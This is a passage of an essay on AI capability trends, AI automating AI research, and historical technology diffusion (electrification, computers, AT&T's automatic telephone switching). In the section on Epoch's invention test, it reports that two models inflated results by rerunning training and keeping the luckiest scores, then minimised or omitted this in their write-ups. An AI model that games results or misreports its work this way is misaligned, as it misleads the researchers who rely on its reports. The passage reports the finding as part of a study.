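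By 2026, AI was becoming too capable for the existing tasks to measure well. METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR considers results above 16 hours on that collection unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and harder tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

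In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, measured on the older tasks. An increase from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than METR's estimate, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it sometimes rests on a few attempts or a guess. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then actually be anywhere between about 12 and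 62 hours. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time but remains untested.

Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the early growth less impressive than it looked. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so Fithian's result gives less reason to discount the growth since early 2025.

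### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace, and a computer can check the answers. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and somebody who already knew the project might need much less time. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but very different time horizons.

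The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level.

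Ramez Naam, who argued earlier that difficulty would hold back self-improvement, now has data from inside AI companies to support his scepticism. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of AI agents' 80 percent horizon, the length of task at which they can be expected to succeed four times out of five. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models of early September a horizon of 26.7 hours. OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9 minutes, so the benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

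Using an 80 percent success rate makes the gap look larger. Suppose a quarter of the requests researchers make are impossible or too vague to carry out. No AI could then succeed 80 percent of the time, even on very short tasks, and its horizon would be close to zero however capable it was. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished, without any help, 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of two or three hours at a 50 percent success rate. This is still only about a tenth of METR's 27 hours, so Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how much real work an AI can do alone.

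Epoch AI reached a similar result when it gave six models tasks that its own staff do, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

### Proofs of long-open problems

AI has gone furthest beyond people in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class called NP. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof contained a completely new construction.

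Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that researchers had relied on this assumption to show that many other problems were hard. Those results have now lost their support. Anthropic published its own refutation, using a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found with no human input.

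OpenAI also proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it built on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). In the same month, mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. P versus NP, the best-known question in computer science, remains open.

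An AI with a time horizon of 27 hours might still solve these problems, even though experts had worked on some of them for decades. A time horizon depends on how often an AI succeeds on a typical task, but a proof has to be found only once. A company can let its strongest models make thousands of attempts and use a proof checker such as Lean to reject the failures at little cost. A hospital can't use this method, because it can't try a thousand treatments on a patient and keep the one that works.

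Progress has sped up most in fields where a computer program can check the work. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can have original insights, but much weaker evidence that it will soon manage a research team or run a company, where no program can check its decisions.

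### Automation inside AI companies

AI research lies between these extremes, because many of its results are quick to check but somebody still has to decide which ideas are worth the computing power. Estimates of how much of this research AI does depend heavily on what counts as research. In Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues collected, AI's share of the code that the company approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. AI completed 1 percent of research and development work with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August.

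If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people worked no faster on the rest, research would speed up by only about 35 percent. The gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining work. It could be smaller if people spend much of the time they save checking the results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research staff ran 3.1 working days of AI agents for every working day of their own. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although OpenAI notes that they had much more computing power to run them on. Udinmwen reports that by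 November some top researchers were running up bills of $23,000 a day, while the agents still failed three-quarters of complex programming tasks on the systems that run OpenAI's models.

None of these numbers measures how much faster AI itself is improving. To estimate that, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. He also notes that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on unreleased models.

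Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. If chips and algorithms each contribute one doubling of effective compute a year, the total is two. To raise it to four while chips still contribute only one, researchers have to find better algorithms three times as fast, which takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace requires nine times as much labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve times, up from about four in the spring.

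This is the most direct evidence yet that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders cannot check most of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Whether the pace will double again depends on r, the returns to research effort, and on whether the supply of computing power for experiments can keep up.

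### Epoch's test of AI as an inventor

A company can get a lot of help from AI while people still supply the important ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could supply them by asking two models to invent a better way to improve an AI system after its initial training. Human researchers had recently published such a method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but the two models had never seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

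GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the gain from the human method. On a more generous reading it achieved 35 percent, but its version made training much slower, and it seems to have copied earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest scores, and their own notes show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A laboratory using such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the human time that automation was supposed to save.

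Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training but still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the published method. This suggests that carrying out the right idea is difficult, as well as having it.

The test is hard because it compares AI with a method that worked well enough for researchers to publish, and most human projects with the same budget would probably fall short of that too. It also covers only one invention. Still, an AI that could replace a research team should make such discoveries fairly often, and these models could not do it once. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

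### How much research is left

The slow view assumes that human-level AI is still a long research effort away. One way to test this is to estimate how many years it would take AI to become able to do tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. This depends on the present horizon and how fast it grows. The table gives the number of years for METR's horizon and for the much lower one that Naam derives from OpenAI's internal work.

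| Horizon now | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, at 50% success | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 minutes, at 80% success | 4 | 13 | 27 |

Starting from the horizon measured on real work instead of benchmarks delays the forecast for year-long tasks by only two years if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. Those tasks are decades away only if the lower horizon is the right one and it doubles about every two years. Naam argues that horizons inside OpenAI grow much more slowly than benchmarks suggest, but his comparison covers only June to October 2026. A few months of data from one company are too little to support a forecast decades ahead. The 3.6-month doubling could also slow if chip supplies tighten or the easier improvements run out.

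An AI that can complete year-long tasks would not necessarily be at human level. METR's tasks include no physical work, and an AI that could complete a year-long software project half the time might still be poor at negotiating a contract or noticing that a project was a bad idea. These gaps could take much longer to close, and no measurement yet shows how long. But the measurements make it hard to argue that AI needs decades more to take over most programming and much of AI research. Anyone who expects human-level AI to remain decades away has to explain why automating so much research would not help close the remaining gaps sooner.

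## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Even if AI automates AI research, firms will still have to put the resulting systems to use. People who expect this to take decades rely mainly on history, especially that of electricity and computers. Both took a long time to spread, for several reasons, but only some of those reasons apply to AI.

### Hybrid corn and the S-shaped curve

Much of the research on how technologies spread goes back to a study of corn. In the early 1930s, American seed companies began to sell hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing genetically different plants. It yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a curve to the share of corn land that farmers planted with hybrids in each state and district. Almost everywhere the share rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, which gives the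 curve the shape of a stretched S. Its formula is

share of land = C / (1 + e^(−s(t − m))).

Here C is the ceiling, s is the speed and m is the year when the share reaches half of C. The share takes four years to climb from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling if s is 1, and eight years if s is 0.5.

Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained most of the regional differences in the spread of hybrid corn by profit. In parts of Iowa, farmers had planted a tenth of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama did not reach that level until after 1948. The South lagged partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and seed companies started where they could sell the most. Once good seed was available, farmers switched fastest where yields were already high, because an increase of 15 to 20 percent meant more extra bushels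 there. The share of corn land at which adoption levelled off also varied. By 1959 it was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60 percent in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where hybrids were profitable only on better or irrigated land.

If profit sets the speed of adoption, a technology with a much larger advantage than hybrid corn should spread faster. Griliches also notes that people notice a large improvement sooner than a small one. Both points support the view that AI will spread quickly, provided that firms can turn its abilities into profit.

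The same formula shows why a fast start is weak evidence of how far a technology will spread. Suppose hybrids cover 1 percent of the land in each of two districts and s is 1 in both, but the ceiling is 100 percent in one district and 30 percent in the other. After two years the shares are 7 and 6 percent, too close to tell which district will stop at 30. After ten years, both have practically reached their ceilings.

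Hybrid corn was also unusually easy to adopt, since a farmer only had to buy different seed. Even so, almost no one planted all their corn land with it the first time. Griliches's figures reflect this caution because he measured the land planted with hybrid corn, whereas most adoption figures only count users.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) presents data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. It finds that technologies do not follow the S-shaped curve when the data include how heavily people use them. The number of homes with electricity stops rising once every home is connected, but the amount of electricity each home uses can keep growing for decades. The share of firms that use AI could therefore level off long before AI has its main effects.

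### From invention to arrival

Countries have adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, according to *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), an update for the World Intellectual Property Organization, found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The table gives some of its results.

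| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Fink and colleagues report that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure does not fit their detailed results, in which the only technologies from after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. Those two lags also make adoption look faster than it was, because the data count everyone who lives within range of a network, including people without a phone.

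An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country. Most people may not use it until much later, and its effects on the economy may come later still. The 41-year average also includes many poor countries, which technologies reached long after they had reached rich ones. It is therefore not a forecast of how long AI will take to transform the United States or Britain. AI has already arrived in both, and in most other places. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70 percent of the world's generative AI traffic at launch but only about 25 percent a month later.

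A technology can arrive in a country quickly without being used heavily. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) estimates the delay in adoption separately from the amount of use. Indonesia adopted steam and motor ships 131 years after Britain, while Vietnam adopted personal computers only 11 years after the United States. But the gap in use, relative to the size of the two economies, was about twice as large for computers as for ships. Across the technologies that Fink and colleagues studied, developing countries' use is about half as intensive as rich countries' use, although mobile networks are an exception.

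### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Electricity is the best-known example of a technology that took decades to have a large effect. "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator), a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, describes this delay, and Pethokoukis (2023) quotes its main figures in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. In 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machines. Neither share reached half until around the 1920s.

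*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a typical steam-powered factory ran. One engine turned long metal shafts along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if workers needed only a few machines, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

Electric motors changed this arrangement in three steps:

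- From 1883, factory owners began to replace the steam engine with an electric motor. They kept the shafts and belts.
- In the 1890s, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that one department could run while the others stood still.
- Over the following decades, and especially in the 1920s, owners gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts.

The first step saved little money, because energy made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production. Even the second step typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, which lowered total costs by less than 1 percent. Owners gained much more by redesigning the factory. Without overhead shafts, they could place machines in the order the work required, install cranes and let in daylight. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories. In 1901, a professor who had collected manufacturers'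 reports said that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

Some manufacturers therefore knew about the main benefit about twenty years before it showed up in national figures. The table combines Devine's figures for electric power and productivity in American manufacturing.

| Year | Electric share of power for machines | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
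|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | About 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12 percent in the ten years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the next ten. Output per unit of capital had been falling for decades but began to rise in the 1920s.

David attributes the delay to the old factories, which still worked and did not pay to scrap. Manufacturers mostly adopted the new layout when they built a new plant. They also needed architects and engineers who knew how to design one, and machine tools with built-in motors. Cheap power came late as well. In 1909, most factory motors still ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, and power companies did not become the main supplier until the following decade. A few owners never changed, and one shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with an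 electric motor in 1962.

Electricity was only one cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, point out that the First World War and new immigration laws ended mass immigration from Europe. After 1920, factory wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each worker, and good business conditions helped them pay for new plants. With a different war or different laws, the surge might have come at another time or been smaller.

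Both sides of the debate about AI can find support in this history. Factories took more than four decades to electrify, but most of the productivity gain came in the last decade. Someone looking at the statistics in 1915 would have had little reason to expect that gain. It was also much smaller outside manufacturing. Total factor productivity rose by about 76 percent in manufacturing during the 1920s, but by only 22 percent in the private economy as a whole.

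Countries that started later could copy what others had worked out. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. If a few firms discover how to organise their work around AI, their competitors may likewise need much less time to do the same. But Britain's manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, while America's had grown by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the gap to differences in schooling and in managers' experience with high wages.

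### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American computing capacity grew about a hundredfold in the 1970s and 1980s, but growth in output per hour fell from more than 3 percent a year in the 1960s to about 1 percent in the 1980s. Economists have blamed the slowdown on oil shocks and other causes, but they still had to explain why computers did not do more to offset it.

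One reason is that computers were less common than Solow's remark suggests. They provided less than 2 percent of the services American firms got from their equipment in 1979, and about 18 percent by 1992. David and Wright estimate that computers had spread about as far through the economy in the late 1980s as electrification had through manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century.

Firms also tended to use computers in the way that was easiest to organise. Many bought personal computers and used them as terminals for the mainframes they already had. Employees produced more and better-looking reports, but the procedures behind the reports stayed much the same. David and Wright compare this to early electric motors, which factory owners added to their existing shafts and belts.

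In the mid-1990s, annual growth in American output per hour rose from about 1.5 percent to nearly 3 percent. Outside the computer industry, much of the gain came from retail, wholesale trade and finance. Computers helped most in firms that had also reorganised their work. This seemed to confirm David's comparison with electricity, but around 2005 growth slowed to roughly its earlier pace.

In 1999, David and Wright hoped that handheld devices, office networks and the internet would bring a sustained surge in productivity. All of these spread widely, but the surge lasted only about ten years. Growth that is 1.3 percentage points faster for nine years leaves output per hour about 12 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, a valuable gain but far smaller than that of the Industrial Revolution. The history of computers is good evidence that large benefits can take decades to arrive.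 It also shows that a long wait does not guarantee a transformation, although people who expect a prolonged transition sometimes assume that it does.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from the way statisticians measure productivity. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson point out that firms have to make many investments before they benefit from a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across the economy and leads to further inventions. Firms retrain people, write new procedures and reorganise their data. National accounts mostly leave out these investments, so firms seem to be using more labour to produce the same output or less. Later, the unrecorded investments raise output, and productivity seems to grow faster than it really does. The three economists call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve.

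Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For one year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. They then return to their old jobs, and the firm makes 15 percent more than it did at the start.

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who make goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers who redesign the work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
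| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Value of the redesign, at cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Output per worker, including the redesign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then jumps by 28 percent. If the statistics counted the redesign as output, productivity would never fall, and it would rise by 15 percent. Even that slightly overstates the improvement, because part of the 15 percent is a return on a year of work by ten people.

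Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this reasoning to computer hardware and software. They calculated that by the end of 2017, total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures. This correction is large, but it had built up over decades, so it would add only modestly to growth in a typical year.

The J-curve means weak productivity figures do not prove that firms are getting nothing from AI. But a technology that took up workers' time without ever making them more productive would cause the same dip. To tell which is happening, researchers need to know how much time and money firms spend on reorganising, and whether the firms that spend the most later become more productive than the rest. The dip could last longer for AI than it did for computers if firms have to reorganise again for each new generation of models.

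### How far the comparison holds

Adoption lags have become shorter, but it is hard to know by how much. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag shrinks by about 1.1 percent for each year later that a technology is invented. Extended to 2022, when ChatGPT came out, their trend gives an average lag of about eight years. But their separate trends give about ten years for rich countries and eight for poor ones, and it is hardly believable that poor countries would adopt a technology sooner.

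Part of the decline also arises because researchers study technologies that have already spread widely. The data of Fink and colleagues end in 2023, so they can include 4G, which took two years to reach most countries, but not a technology invented in 2009 that needs 40. This makes recent technologies seem to spread faster than they really do. Leaving out failures has a similar effect, since an invention that never catches on has no adoption lag to average. AI as a whole has already caught on, but many individual AI products may still fail.

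The time between a technology's arrival and its economic effect may not have shortened. Electricity took about 40 years, from the first power stations in the early 1880s to the 1920s. David counted from the first memory chips and microprocessors around 1970, so computers took about 25 years to have an effect in the mid-1990s. Counting from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s, they took more than 40. The right starting date is also unclear for AI. Adding 25 years to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gives 2037. Adding 40 years to the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2062.

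Some of the causes that delayed earlier technologies may not apply to AI. Electrification required power stations, cables and new factory buildings, while most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need to use AI. AI does need data centres, but its customers do not have to build them. Adoption lags for other technologies also suggest that the need for new infrastructure slows adoption. Solar power and electric cars took decades to spread, although they are recent inventions, while the internet could run over existing telephone lines. Robots are more comparable to electricity, because somebody has to manufacture them and many workplaces would need rebuilding.

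The shortage of experts may also matter less if AI can help with its own deployment. Electric motors could not help design the factories that used them, so the earlier cases don't show how much time such help would save.

Organisations and laws still change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, and this delays the spread of new technology. Many banks and hospitals also run on old software that still works, and replacing it can be as unattractive as scrapping a good steam-powered factory. David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, stressed that chance and earlier choices affect how a new technology replaces an old one. He and Wright later warned against using the history of electricity to predict when computers would raise productivity. They thought it supported only the conclusion that it was too early to be disappointed.

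National averages also don't show the decisions of individual firms. Firms sometimes delay adopting a technology even when they have the money, the engineers and a working machine, as AT&T did with automatic telephone switching.

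## Why AT&T took ninety years to automate one job

In 1889 Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a machine that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, which came to run most of the American telephone system, installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island, California.

AT&T had good reason to automate its operators' work quickly. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were operators. Its engineers expected machines to reduce the number of operators it needed by 70 to 80 percent. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why automation took so long.

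The usual explanations for slow adoption do not account for AT&T's delay. The company was enormous, with skilled managers and easy access to capital. Its engineers knew the technology well, having studied other companies' automatic exchanges in 1904 and tested equipment almost continuously from 1907. AT&T made its own equipment, so no outside supplier could hold it up. The Great Depression and wartime copper shortages interrupted the work, but only for a few years each.

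The ninety years fall into three periods:

| Period | Main events | AT&T telephones with dial service at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1919 | AT&T tests automatic switching but keeps its operators | Almost none |
| 1919–1940 | Most large cities change over | 60% |
| 1940–1978 | Smaller towns follow | All |

Dial service reached half of AT&T's telephones within about twenty years of the first installation. Twenty years is still slow, but the halfway date is a better guide to when the technology changed most people's lives than the date the last island got it.

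### The work around the switchboard

In the first period, the machines were not good enough. AT&T's early trials showed no real savings and no better service than operators gave, and automatic switching didn't match operators on speed and accuracy until the 1910s. Other companies' choices also suggest that the machines were a large part of the problem. Thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1894. They could have built automatic exchanges from the start, but only a handful did, and they did so especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock.

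Feigenbaum and Gross put more weight on the connections between switching and the rest of the business. AT&T had designed nearly everything on the assumption that a person would answer each call, so it had to change much more than the switchboard:

- **Numbering:** In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but a dial could send only digits. AT&T solved this by matching letters to the digits on the dial. Someone who used to ask for "Main 1234", for example, could dial MAI and then 1234.
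- **Billing:** The operator who took a call also timed it and wrote the ticket for the bill. Other workers had to take over these tasks.
- **Pricing:** Machines replaced wages, which rose with the number of calls, with a large cost at the start. This changed the basis for AT&T's prices, and regulators had to approve any new ones.
- **Equipment:** Exchanges needed new wiring and sometimes new buildings, and customers needed new telephones. AT&T also had to develop switchboards that could pass calls between automatic and manual exchanges.
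- **Customer habits:** AT&T taught people to dial through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations. Some customers resented having to do it themselves.

AT&T eventually developed a routine for converting its exchanges. In a 2023 draft of *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross describe two to three years of preparation for each exchange. Workers then moved the wires to the new machines, and everybody in the area began to dial.

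### The integral task

Feigenbaum and Gross call a task "integral" if it interacts with all of a firm's other activities, which makes it hard to change without changing those activities too. A weak link is a task that limits how much a firm can produce. Telephone switching was both, because the switchboard limited AT&T's growth and was hard to replace.

In their model, a firm has n activities. Each combines a task of its own with the integral task, and the firm can leave either task to people or automate it. The cost of one activity, per unit of output, is

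g = 1 − (α/2) · k − β · m.

Here k is how many of the two tasks the firm has automated (0, 1 or 2), so α is the saving from automating both. The variable m is 1 if people do both tasks or machines do both, and 0 otherwise, so β is the benefit of using the same technology for both. Automating any task also has a fixed cost, θ.

Suppose that α is 0.2, β is 0.15 and the firm has ten activities.

| Tasks the firm automates | Cost of each activity | Fixed cost |
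|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0 |
| Only the integral task | 0.90 | θ |
| All tasks | 0.65 | 11θ |

Automating only the integral task makes every activity more expensive, so the firm wouldn't adopt the machine even if it were free. This happens whenever β is larger than α/2. Automating everything reduces costs by almost a quarter, but the firm has to pay for eleven changes at once, which makes sense only if it sells enough to recover the money. The firm might therefore wait years and then automate everything at once.

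A better machine can remove the obstacle. If α doubles to 0.4, automating only the integral task reduces the cost of each activity to 0.80, so the firm may buy the machine even though it fits badly. The model explains why a capable firm might reasonably not adopt a useful machine, but it does not show how long AT&T should have waited, because nobody has measured α or β for its business.

### Large cities first

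Once AT&T had a workable system, the size of a city largely determined when it got dial service. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. As a city grew, operators had to reach more switchboard positions and learn more exchange names, and calls had to pass through more operators. A 1930 AT&T memo warned that the company would soon need to hire most of the young women in its recruiting pool.

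The 2023 draft gives the average adult population, in 1910, of the cities that changed over in each period:

| First changeover | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 117,000 |
| 1926–1930 | 44,000 |
| 1931–1935 | 18,000 |
| 1936–1940 | 9,000 |
| None by April 1940 | 4,000 |

By 1940, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7 percent of those outside the top 500. Small towns had to wait until the machines improved or the towns grew. Since over 40 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940, this took decades.

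Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections. A city with ten times as many subscribers would then save about a hundred times as much by automating. That probably exaggerates the difference, because operators only connect the calls people make. In the industry figures they report, employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had installed any dial telephones. Costs may still have risen in the largest cities, but the national figures don't show a rapid increase.

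Much of the long delay after 1940 therefore happened because operators were still cheaper than machines in many small towns, not because anyone resisted a cheaper machine. Jones and Tonetti's growth model treats every delay in automation as a period when people are still cheaper, which may be roughly right for these towns. The comparison with AI is less direct, since a small firm can rent AI over the internet without buying the equivalent of a telephone exchange. But it may still have to pay somebody to connect the AI to its records and check its work, and those costs are a greater burden for a firm with ten customers than for one with ten thousand.

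### New jobs at the telephone company

If AT&T had to reorganise to automate, its workforce should have changed in other ways besides losing operators. To test this, Feigenbaum and Gross searched 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates of local changeovers and matched those dates with census records from 1910 to 1940. They focused on cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, most of which switched all at once. They compared employment before and after the changeover in 261 of these cities with employment in almost 2,600 that had not changed over by 1940.

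They put the fall in the number of operators at nearly 50 percent, although the main estimate in the 2023 draft works out at about 36 percent. Companies still needed operators for long-distance, information and emergency calls, and those who remained were older on average. The number of electrical engineers, mechanics, clerks and managers rose, while the number of electricians fell. Each manager also supervised far fewer people, since a few supervisors could oversee long rows of operators.

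These results are good evidence that AT&T reorganised its work, but weaker evidence that the need to reorganise caused the delay, because a company that found the change easy would also have hired mechanics to maintain its new machines.

### The operators and the women who came after them

The number of operators in the telephone industry kept rising until 1930, when it reached about 180,000. The network was growing faster than machines were replacing people, so for a decade the losses in individual cities did not show up in national totals.

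Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next to see what happened to the women who lost their jobs. Because most women changed their names when they married, the researchers relied on family trees compiled by users of a genealogy website. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without a changeover.

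Ten years later, women in the cities that had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 at the start were also about 7 points less likely to have any job. Operators who were still working had moved into occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those of operators elsewhere. A smaller survey, published by the US Women's Bureau in 1933, had similar results. Of 78 displaced operators, 51 had work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company, but many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

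Women who reached working age after a changeover did better. Feigenbaum and Gross studied young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T mainly hired. The share who worked as operators fell by about 0.7 percentage points, but the share who worked at all hardly changed, and more became secretaries, typists and waitresses. However, the 95 percent interval for the change in overall employment runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of 0.9, which does not rule out a loss as large as the fall in operator jobs.

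The slow pace probably helped displaced operators. They could move to a city that still used manual switching, and some did move away. Turnover was also as high as 40 percent a year, so many would have left soon anyway. The job losses seem to have done more harm in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, when other employers were hiring fewer young women. If AI replaced several large occupations across the country within a few years, displaced workers would have fewer places to go.

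### Regulation and competition

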